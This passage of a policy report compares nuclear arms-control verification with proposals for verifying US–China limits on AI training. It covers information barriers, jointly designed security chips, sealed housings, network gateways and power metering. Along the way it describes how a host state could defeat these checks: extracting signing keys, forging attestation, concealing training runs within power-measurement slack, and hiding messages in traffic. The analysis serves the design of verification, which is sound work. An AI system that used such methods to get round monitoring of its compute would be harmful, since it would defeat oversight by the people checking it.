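Every measurement produced the right lights, such as three green ones for 3.5 kg of plutonium with a ratio of 0.07. On the last day the operators disguised a known sample as a secret item and measured it in secure mode. They also opened a door, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power, and the device shut down as designed. This is good evidence that the device worked, but the tests used no real warhead component, so neither side had to risk a secret or rely on the result.

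Thron and colleagues do not expect authentication to give absolute confidence. The Americans' confidence came partly from having helped write the specifications and followed the design for years. Luke (2010) concludes in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* that adversaries can design equipment together if the problem is narrow and their engineers talk constantly. In the early stages the two teams met twice a year and held monthly calls. Even so, the demonstration came more than eleven years after the experts began work in December 1997, and staff turnover caused some of the delays.

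Secrecy also made the equipment harder to repair. Two earlier American prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when engineers could not see any diagnostic data.

### The UK–Norway Initiative

Britain and Norway began their project in 2007, the first of its kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), each country built a prototype information barrier from a joint design, with standard commercial components. In June 2009 they tried both in a mock weapons laboratory in Norway, swapping roles so that Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain sent the inspectors. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt, and the information barrier detected it all four times.

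The inspectors also had to know that nobody had opened a container or room overnight. They mixed glitter into adhesive, put it on seals the host had supplied, and photographed the random pattern, which would be very hard to copy. Later they took another photograph and switched quickly between the two images to spot any difference. The method worked well, but some seals peeled off painted walls, and the inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal.

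The exercise left two larger problems unsolved. The host supplied all the equipment used inside the laboratory, and the inspectors only pretended to authenticate it. They also had no way to prove that the object was the declared weapon, which specialists call the *initialization problem*. A correct green light shows that a container holds the right kind of material, which may not have come from a warhead. Attestation has a similar gap, because a true report from one chip does not cover chips the host has not declared.

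The two countries later tested the device on real plutonium, including at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. They also wrote its software in two programming languages to learn which version was easier to authenticate. But Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes it as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection. Britain and Norway are allies, so their cooperation is weaker evidence about rivals than the work in Sarov.

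### One device to use and another to take apart

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose a way around the dispute over who examines the device last:

1. Both states design the device together and allow no "black boxes", meaning parts that either side does not fully understand.
2. The host checks several identical copies for leaks.
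3. The inspectors choose one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home. Both states seal the spares, so neither can open them unnoticed.
4. The inspectors examine the copy they took home, and can take it apart.
5. Both sides test the other copy at the host's site.
6. They use it for the inspection.

The host can then keep the device that measured the secret item, and the inspectors never need to open it.

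Suppose the host has altered five of ten copies, and the inspectors choose at random one copy to use and another to take home. The host succeeds if they use an altered copy and take home a sound one, which has a probability of 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28 per cent. If they take home four copies instead, the probability falls to about 2 per cent. The host would then do best to alter only two copies, which would give it about an 11 per cent chance of success.

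This assumes that the inspectors recognise an altered copy when they take it apart, and that nobody changes the other copy after the choice. In *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues therefore say that random selection changes the problem rather than solving it. The inspectors get more time and a better laboratory, but they must also watch a device in the host's building. In the next British–Norwegian exercise, in 2010, the host supplied and operated the equipment but accepted random selection and a later check, according to a presentation by the United Kingdom-Norway Initiative (2012).

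### A processor from the 1970s

Most designers of information barriers wanted simple electronics, but many used fairly complex parts. One American system ran Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser's first prototype ran Linux on a modern processor whose design was secret.

For their second, they used an Apple IIe home computer with a 6502 processor, which dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors. The device first records a *template*, the radiation pattern of an item that both sides accept as genuine. It then sorts the gamma rays from each new item into 12 energy ranges and calculates

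χ² = sum of (M − T)² ÷ T

where M is the measured count in a range and T is the template's count. If the template has 400 counts in one range and the new item has 440, that range adds 40² ÷ 400 = 4 to the total. A large total means that the items differ. Each measurement took two to three minutes. In 150 measurements of a matching item and 150 of a slightly different one, the totals never overlapped.

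A simple chip helps because people can check all of it. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502, worked out its complete circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors. A hidden program would also have very little room, since the device's own software takes only about 4,000 bytes.

The processor's age also makes sabotage through it harder. Somebody in the 1970s would have had to plant a flaw that nobody found for forty years and that happened to defeat software not yet written. This argument holds only if the chip is really that old. A company still makes the 6502, and a state could put a new chip in an old package. Kütt and Glaser therefore suggested comparing X-ray images of the chip with the known circuit, or confirming its age directly. Their prototype also needed two custom circuit boards, and they tested it on small laboratory sources, not warheads.

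### What treaties have used

Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that almost thirty years of research had not produced a viable and widely accepted information barrier. The *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* from IPNDV, a partnership of states with and without nuclear weapons, reports that participants were more hopeful. They thought that potentially applicable technologies should allow several countries to monitor dismantlement together. That forecast is reasonable, but an exercise among willing partners does not show that a nuclear power would accept an information barrier next to a real warhead.

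Actual treaties have avoided the problem. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that an object declared non-nuclear really was. A reading close to natural background reveals no weapon secrets, so inspectors needed no information barrier. The host could also examine their equipment in advance.

States have also left activities out of treaties when they could not agree on how to inspect them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), which draws warnings for AI from arms control, begins with the test ban talks of early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the number of inspections a year. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where they were hardest to tell from earthquakes.

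### How far the comparison extends to AI chips

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds plausible similarities between verifying nuclear arms and verifying AI, such as the need to protect secrets, deal with well-resourced adversaries and check a whole country's stock of items with civilian and military uses. But it expects states to be less willing to accept costly verification for AI. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* is more optimistic, arguing that verification technology made extraordinary nuclear cooperation possible. Counting missiles from satellites and at bases did make such cooperation possible, but information barriers did not.

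The comparison with AI is also strongest for counting. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) suggests that inspectors could visit data centres to count chips and examine them for tampering, perhaps under a treaty like the START nuclear treaty. Inspectors need few trusted electronics to count chips, but examining them is much harder.

Each GPU in the Dell server described earlier has about 92 billion transistors, nearly 22 million times as many as the 6502. Nobody could check them all with the methods that worked on the 6502. The argument from age also fails, because companies now design AI chips knowing that governments may want to use them for verification.

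One side's companies also make the chips. If the United States monitored NVIDIA GPUs in China, the inspectors' side would have built the machine, and China would fear hidden functions, as it did with the H20. If China used Huawei's chips, it would own the computing, build the machine and control the building, the situation Glaser warned about. The two states could design a chip together, but Luke's conditions would be hard to meet because an AI accelerator is a general-purpose product and its design is a valuable trade secret.

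Firmware updates add a problem that the nuclear devices largely avoided because their programs were in memory that nobody could rewrite. After each security fix, such as those AMD has repeatedly issued to stop forged attestation reports, two rival governments would have to review the new firmware, install it and reseal the machines.

Random selection is easier with AI chips in one respect, because factories make huge numbers of identical ones. If somebody had altered 1 per cent of a large batch, inspectors would need to take apart about 300 chips for a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one. At roughly $29,000 a chip, the price of Humain's first approved purchase, those chips would cost less than $9 million. But inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration among billions of transistors. Taking chips apart, like reviewing firmware, also wouldn't detect false certificates.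 Inspectors standing next to an information barrier don't have that problem, because they see its light themselves and don't depend on anyone's signing key.

Finally, inspectors who doubt an instrument's green light can ask to measure the plutonium again with another instrument. With AI there may be nothing left to measure, because computations "do not leave physical traces" (AI Frontiers, *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*). If a host deleted the model and the records of a forbidden training run, the chips would look the same as chips that had done permitted work.

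## Could rival governments share a hardware root of trust?

Rival governments could probably check each other's AI computing with equipment that both accept, but no AI chip available today could serve as a root of trust for both. The more promising designs combine devices from each side or measure a data centre from outside, instead of relying on a single chip. A cheater would then have to defeat equipment supplied by someone else. Engineers were testing parts of such systems in 2026. The United States and China have announced talks about AI, but no verification measures.

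### What a jointly trusted root would have to do

Suppose again that the United States and China agree to limit their AI training runs. Call the government whose chips are under examination the host, and the other one the inspecting side. In a real agreement each would play both parts. A jointly trusted root would have to meet four conditions:

1. Neither side can forge a report alone.
2. Neither side can disable verification alone.
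3. Both sides can inspect the design and take samples apart.
4. The equipment shows whether the host complied, but does not reveal its models, data or code.

No design can fully meet the condition on disabling, because a host can always cut the power in its own building. At most, engineers can ensure that the other side notices at once and cannot use the equipment to switch off the host's chips.

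The conditions also conflict. If every report needs both sides' approval, nobody can forge one alone, but either side can block one.

### One vendor's root, with inspectors

The two governments could keep a single root, such as NVIDIA's, and let Chinese inspectors examine the design and the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly from the American research organisation RAND, describes the attraction of using a chip's own security features. The chip has direct access to the code and data it is running, whereas an outside device has to infer them.

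Inspectors would check a chip by stripping it one layer at a time, photographing each layer with an electron microscope and comparing the pictures with the design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by using a separate copy of the chip for each layer and scanning the copies simultaneously. NVIDIA would have to disclose its design. However, Baker and colleagues note reports that thieves have already taken much of the intellectual property behind leading AI chips, so disclosure might do less harm than it seems.

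*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Oxford, reports that nobody knows how to image a leading chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying it, or how to prove that two such chips are identical. Inspectors therefore have to judge the chips in use from a sample that they destroy.

If a cheater has altered a fraction *p* of the chips, and inspectors test *k* chips at random, the probability that they find at least one altered chip is

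1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

In the earlier example, where 1 per cent of the chips are altered and inspectors test 300, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. That chance is almost the same whether the host owns a hundred thousand chips or a million. But the calculation assumes that the test always recognises an alteration. If it recognised only one in ten, the chance would fall to about 26 per cent. It would fall by the same amount if the cheater altered only 0.1 per cent of the chips. In either case, the inspectors would need about 3,000 tests to restore the 95 per cent chance.

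Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest testing one security device in every 1,000 produced. This would give a 63 per cent chance of catching a cheater who altered 1,000 devices, but a cheater who altered only one would almost certainly escape. Harack and colleagues warn that one altered device might be enough, for example if it gave an outsider access to the unencrypted data of a whole group of linked chips.

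Taking apart a sample of chips, or even the entire stock, cannot reveal whether someone has copied NVIDIA's root signing key, because copying the key does not change the chips.

A single vendor's root therefore fails the condition on forgery, however many chips the inspectors examine. It also fails the condition on disabling, because the vendor can withhold collateral. Baker and colleagues add that a chip's designer can normally sign its firmware updates. They think rivals would need a secure way to revoke keys to stop the designer from abusing this power.

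### Two signatures from separate roots

If a valid report needs one signature from an American root and another from a Chinese root, a copied American key is no longer enough to forge one. If Washington ordered an American chipmaker to sign a false report, the report would still lack the Chinese signature.

The most detailed proposal of this kind builds on *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first of three reports commissioned by Britain's research agency ARIA, proposes putting an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate *guarantee processor*. It monitors the AI chip, can enforce rules on it and signs statements about what the chip has done. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each design and make a guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both,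 and the device would lock if their outputs differed. They guess that this might raise the cost of the security equipment from 5 to 10 per cent, which they consider bearable.

If a mismatch locks the device, either bloc could shut down the other's AI chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer. The design would be safer if a mismatch raised an alarm and left the chips running. Harack and colleagues suggest a similar design for network equipment, which adds a third system from a credible third party and automatically alerts everyone when the records differ.

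If the third party also signed reports, and any two of the three signatures were enough, neither rival could forge or block a report alone. But either could do both with the third party's help, so the choice of third party would matter a great deal. Choosing a company from a neutral country would not guarantee its independence, since the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines.

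Two signatures give less protection against the host than they seem to. Both processors would sit in the host's building, and the host's own chipmaker would hold one of the root keys. To forge a report, the host would only need to extract the other key from the other side's processor, as researchers have already done with Intel servers. So a second root protects against a vendor that secretly copies its own key, but not against physical attacks.

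Both processors could also work correctly and still sign a false statement if the same AI chip sent them false data. Harack and colleagues therefore propose two mechanisms that draw on different evidence, one using the confidential computing features in the AI chips and the other using separate equipment that records network traffic. Each would have its own root of trust, and a cheater would have to make both report the same false information.

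Some researchers want to require several governments' consent before a chip can run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes spreading thousands of small security blocks across an AI chip so that it works only with a valid authorisation. Several independent parties might have to approve each authorisation. No government could then authorise the chip alone, but if approval had to be unanimous, any one government could switch it off by refusing. A majority rule would avoid that, though a host country might still fear that its rivals would form a majority.

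### Rechecking work on hardware each side trusts

The inspecting side could avoid relying on the host's signature by repeating some of the host's work. During a training run, the host would save copies of the model at intervals, along with the data it used. Inspectors would then rerun a few randomly chosen stretches on their own machines and check whether the results approximately matched. A forged attestation report would not help the host, because the inspectors' results would still have to match the model it claimed to have trained.

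The host might still invent records for a run that never took place, and Baker and colleagues say inspectors would need further tests to rule this out. If the inspectors use the same model of chip as the host, a hidden function in that chip could affect both runs. To avoid this, they could ask the host to convert its code to run on chips from the inspectors' own suppliers. They could also imitate the host's chips in software, but one expert estimated that this would cost about 10,000 times as much as using real ones, so they could do it only for very small samples.

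The secrecy condition fails because the inspecting side needs the host's model and training data to repeat the work. Baker and colleagues propose splitting control of a small computing site. The inspecting side would supply and operate the computers, while the host would control the surrounding room, block radio signals and check that nobody left with a storage device.

Harack and colleagues would put the site in a neutral country, where both sides could inspect the equipment and would have to agree before anything entered or left. Each side might also keep the right to erase or destroy every device there if it feared a raid. That would protect secrets but let either side end verification alone. Harack and colleagues say that no robust solution to the site's security problems is publicly known, and that several of their proposals depend on whether such a site is feasible.

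Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that the two sides would need confidence that none of the many companies in the supply chain for the site's own chips had planted a backdoor. A shared data centre thus reduces the number of AI chips that both governments must trust, but not to zero.

*Zero-knowledge proofs* could in principle replace trusted hardware. They let someone prove that a computation was correct without revealing the secret data used in it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) favours this approach because anyone can check such a proof without trusting the machine that produced it, but identifies the computation needed to make the proofs as the main obstacle. A proof also covers only the computation the host chose to prove, so it cannot rule out a secret training run on other chips.

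### Openly designed security chips

A guarantee processor could be much simpler than a GPU, since it only has to monitor and sign. Engineers could adapt open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra for the security hardware and seL4 for the operating system kernel.

An older manufacturing process would also make the finished chip easier to check. Harack and colleagues say that existing methods can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features than those of today's leading chips. An extreme example is the Apple IIe's processor, which designers of nuclear measuring equipment chose for the same reason.

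Publishing a design does not guarantee that everybody understands it. Aarne and Petrie cite Dual_EC_DRBG, an American standard for random number generation that many cryptographers suspect the National Security Agency deliberately weakened. The standard was public, but the suspected weakness lay in constants whose origin nobody had explained. Aarne and Petrie think very suspicious governments might insist on designing a new chip together, with each side justifying every choice.

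The two sides would then have to monitor the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose locking its machines so that they can make only the agreed design, stationing staff from each bloc there, and sending finished chips to randomly chosen testing sites. Each buyer would also receive a random selection of chips, so that a cheater could not arrange to buy the altered ones.

These measures would largely satisfy the inspection condition, but not the forgery condition. Somebody still has to create the signing keys, and the governments can't tell from an open blueprint whether anyone kept a copy of them. The two governments could have each chip generate its own key, then watch as the public half is recorded. That would at least remove the single master key that can certify any number of chips that don't exist.

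A trustworthy security chip also cannot do the AI work itself. Scher and Thiergart note that open processors are far slower than current AI hardware. The two sides would have to attach the open chip to a GPU that one of them does not trust and make sure the GPU could not bypass it.

### Sealed housings

A housing around the AI chip and the guarantee processor would stop the host from bypassing the connection between them or extracting a key. It would need to resist a government with plenty of time and spare copies to practise on. Aarne and Petrie are less confident in the housing than in the processor, because engineers can prove mathematically that software or a circuit follows its specification, but have no equally good way to verify physical defences.

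They suggest putting one housing inside another, with each bloc making one. Alternatively, each bloc could make the housings for the other's chips, which would give each a strong reason to build something the other couldn't open. Either way, a housing that disables the chip when it detects tampering could also disable it when there has been none, by mistake or because its maker planned it. Sealed housings make forgery harder, but they may fail the condition on disabling.

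Harack and colleagues apply the idea to military computing. Both sides would check a shipping container full of AI servers, and the host would then move it to a secret location. Sensors inside would keep reporting that nobody had opened it. If the container lost contact for more than an agreed number of seconds, the host would have to bring it back for inspection.

But the sensors could reveal where the container was. A rival could set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse, see exactly when the container's sensors reacted, and repeat this from other places until it had located the container. Shielding and less precise sensors would help, but Harack and colleagues call the whole proposal highly speculative.

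### Recording traffic at the edge of a data centre

The design that comes closest to meeting all four conditions does not use a shared processor. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe a gateway on every cable between an AI data centre and the outside world. They chose this approach partly because a survey by Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single method of checking a chip's design or manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

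The gateway would work as follows:

1. Data enters or leaves the data centre through the gateway.
2. The gateway rewrites parts of each packet that could carry a hidden message, such as its timing and certain numbers in its header. The two sides generate the replacement numbers together, with a *coin-flip protocol*. In such a protocol, each side commits to a secret number before seeing the other's, and they combine the two, so neither can choose the result.
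3. The gateway calculates a hash of the packet's contents and sends only the hash to the inspecting side. The host keeps the contents.
4. A passive splitter divides the light in the optical fibre that carries the hashes. The host can see everything that the inspecting side receives and confirm that it contains no secrets.
5. Later, the inspecting side picks some hashes at random. The host must send the matching data to a protected facility, which checks whether the declared work really produced it.

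The host cannot substitute different data afterwards because the hash would not match. Sampling also works better here than on chips because anyone can recognise a wrong hash. If the host has misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, 3,200 random challenges have about a 96 per cent chance of revealing it, no matter how much data passes through the gateway.

However, the gateway records only what crosses the boundary. A host could train a forbidden model inside, and the system aims only to stop the host from sending that model out over the network. Inspectors would still have to make sure there was no hidden cable or radio transmitter and nobody left with a disk. Companies could also hide messages in the prompts that enter the data centre, a problem Cankaya and colleagues leave for future work.

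The protected facility remains the weakest part. It has to read the host's secret data, so the two sides again need a computer they both trust. The gateway meets the secrecy condition by moving the secrets elsewhere. It would also put a rival's equipment in the path of all the data centre's traffic, so the host would want to be sure that a fault in that equipment could not cut the data centre off.

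### Measuring power

A power meter needs no access to the host's software, and the host cannot easily do a large computation without using electricity. If a data centre used much more energy than its declared work required, inspectors would have reason to suspect it was also running something else.

But the energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the data, the voltage and other choices that the host controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much secret work this uncertainty could hide. Leaving out cooling and other overheads, the energy limit is

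hidden operations ≤ declared operations × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose a machine could do 100 units of work in a day and the host declares 50. Each declared unit might plausibly use between 1 and 1.6 units of energy, while a hidden one might use as little as 0.5. The host could use 1 unit of energy for each declared unit of work and claim to have used 1.6. That would leave 50 × 0.6 = 30 units of energy, enough for 60 units of hidden work.

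Kimpson and colleagues measured the real ranges on NVIDIA's A100 GPUs. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work might use a simpler number format, in which an A100 does twice as many operations a second. This is an upper bound that a real machine might not reach, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 41 per cent.

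The bound fell to 5.9 per cent when the inspecting side got much more help, including the ability to rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, that would still leave room for the work of 590 GPUs. Power readings can help confirm other evidence, but if inspectors have nothing else, the host can make a false declaration that looks true.

More detailed readings might distinguish types of work, but they could also expose secrets. Harack and colleagues note that someone who samples a GPU's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data, even with confidential computing switched on. The two sides would have to choose a level of detail that catches large violations without giving away the host's model.

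### How soon could any of this work?

The published estimates range from months to many years, depending mostly on whether somebody has to redesign the AI chips.

| What somebody would have to build | Estimate | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration gateway | A small team of engineers for a few months | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Monitoring devices outside the AI chips | Perhaps as little as several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
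| New security features inside AI chips | Several years before enough chips have them | Harack and colleagues |
| A data centre that both sides trust | Possibly years of collaboration | Scher and Thiergart |
| A full system for rules on data centre computing | A few years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

The estimates of months seem plausible for a prototype but optimistic for equipment that rivals would rely on. The American and Russian device for measuring plutonium was far simpler and still took more than eleven years. Rivals who feared imminent danger from AI might move faster and could start with imperfect equipment.

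Existing attestation is not ready for this purpose either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies the use of TEEs to prove what an AI chip has been doing as still needing research and development. If the two governments relied on features built into the chips and later found a flaw they could not repair, replacing the chips would be very expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100 GPUs, roughly one year of NVIDIA's shipments at the time, would cost $120 billion.

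Some practical work began in 2026. Amodo, a British hardware engineering company, was building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, was running a testbed on H100 servers. A government-funded team there tries to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reported the current drawn by an H200, as measured with Amodo's sensors.

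These projects can show whether the equipment works and how a skilled attacker might defeat it, but not whether China would accept a tap built by an American or British company. Lucid is right to let an outside team publish negative findings, because a rival government has little reason to believe tests that developers run on their own products.

There are already many proposals for international AI agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed ones, and a single source can contain up to a hundred separate measures. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo, which builds such tools and would benefit from any funding.

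Sceptics object on political as well as technical grounds. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that states could learn to defeat the monitoring, or that the mere suspicion that they had could undermine an agreement. A successful public test does not fully answer this objection, because governments keep their best attacks secret. If independent researchers failed to break a device, China could still reasonably ask what American intelligence agencies know about it, and the United States could ask the same about Chinese agencies.

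*The Closing Window* suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch off their AI chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. This requires no root of trust, but the states would lose all the income and discoveries the chips could have produced, so governments would probably accept it only in an emergency.

People can also provide evidence that does not depend on the chips. Baker and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work, some of which could begin with little preparation. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people with contributing to GPT-4, and a project of that size would be hard to keep secret. Secrecy will become easier if AI systems take over more of the work and fewer people need to know about it.

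### The US–China talks of September and November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at two summits that autumn. In September they agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also reported faster work on military crisis communications. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the two governments had begun a dialogue on what they agreed to call "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November.

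The US and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third summit of the year. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US government said both leaders believed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side explained how this would work.

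The two governments announced no verification measures at either summit, such as inspections, shared monitoring equipment or a jointly trusted chip. An incident channel could still help by establishing regular contact, which engineers needed before they could design nuclear measuring devices together. But each government can decide what to report through the channel, and the other has no agreed way to check.

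The promise about military decisions would also be one of the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues expect that five years of serious work could make rules on data centre computing verifiable, but checks on AI-enabled weapons would remain limited even then. Weapons move, and armed forces have strong reasons to hide where their weapons are and how they work. The available designs would be much better suited to verifying a limit on large training runs, because the chips stay in large buildings with a known number of cables.

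The United States and China still treat chips mainly as something to compete over. The United States tightened its export rules just before the Shenzhen meeting, and China had earlier accused NVIDIA of building a backdoor into the H20. Joint work on a small, openly designed network tap would be a more realistic start than a shared AI chip, because neither government would have to give the other its best technology and both could take the tap apart to inspect it.
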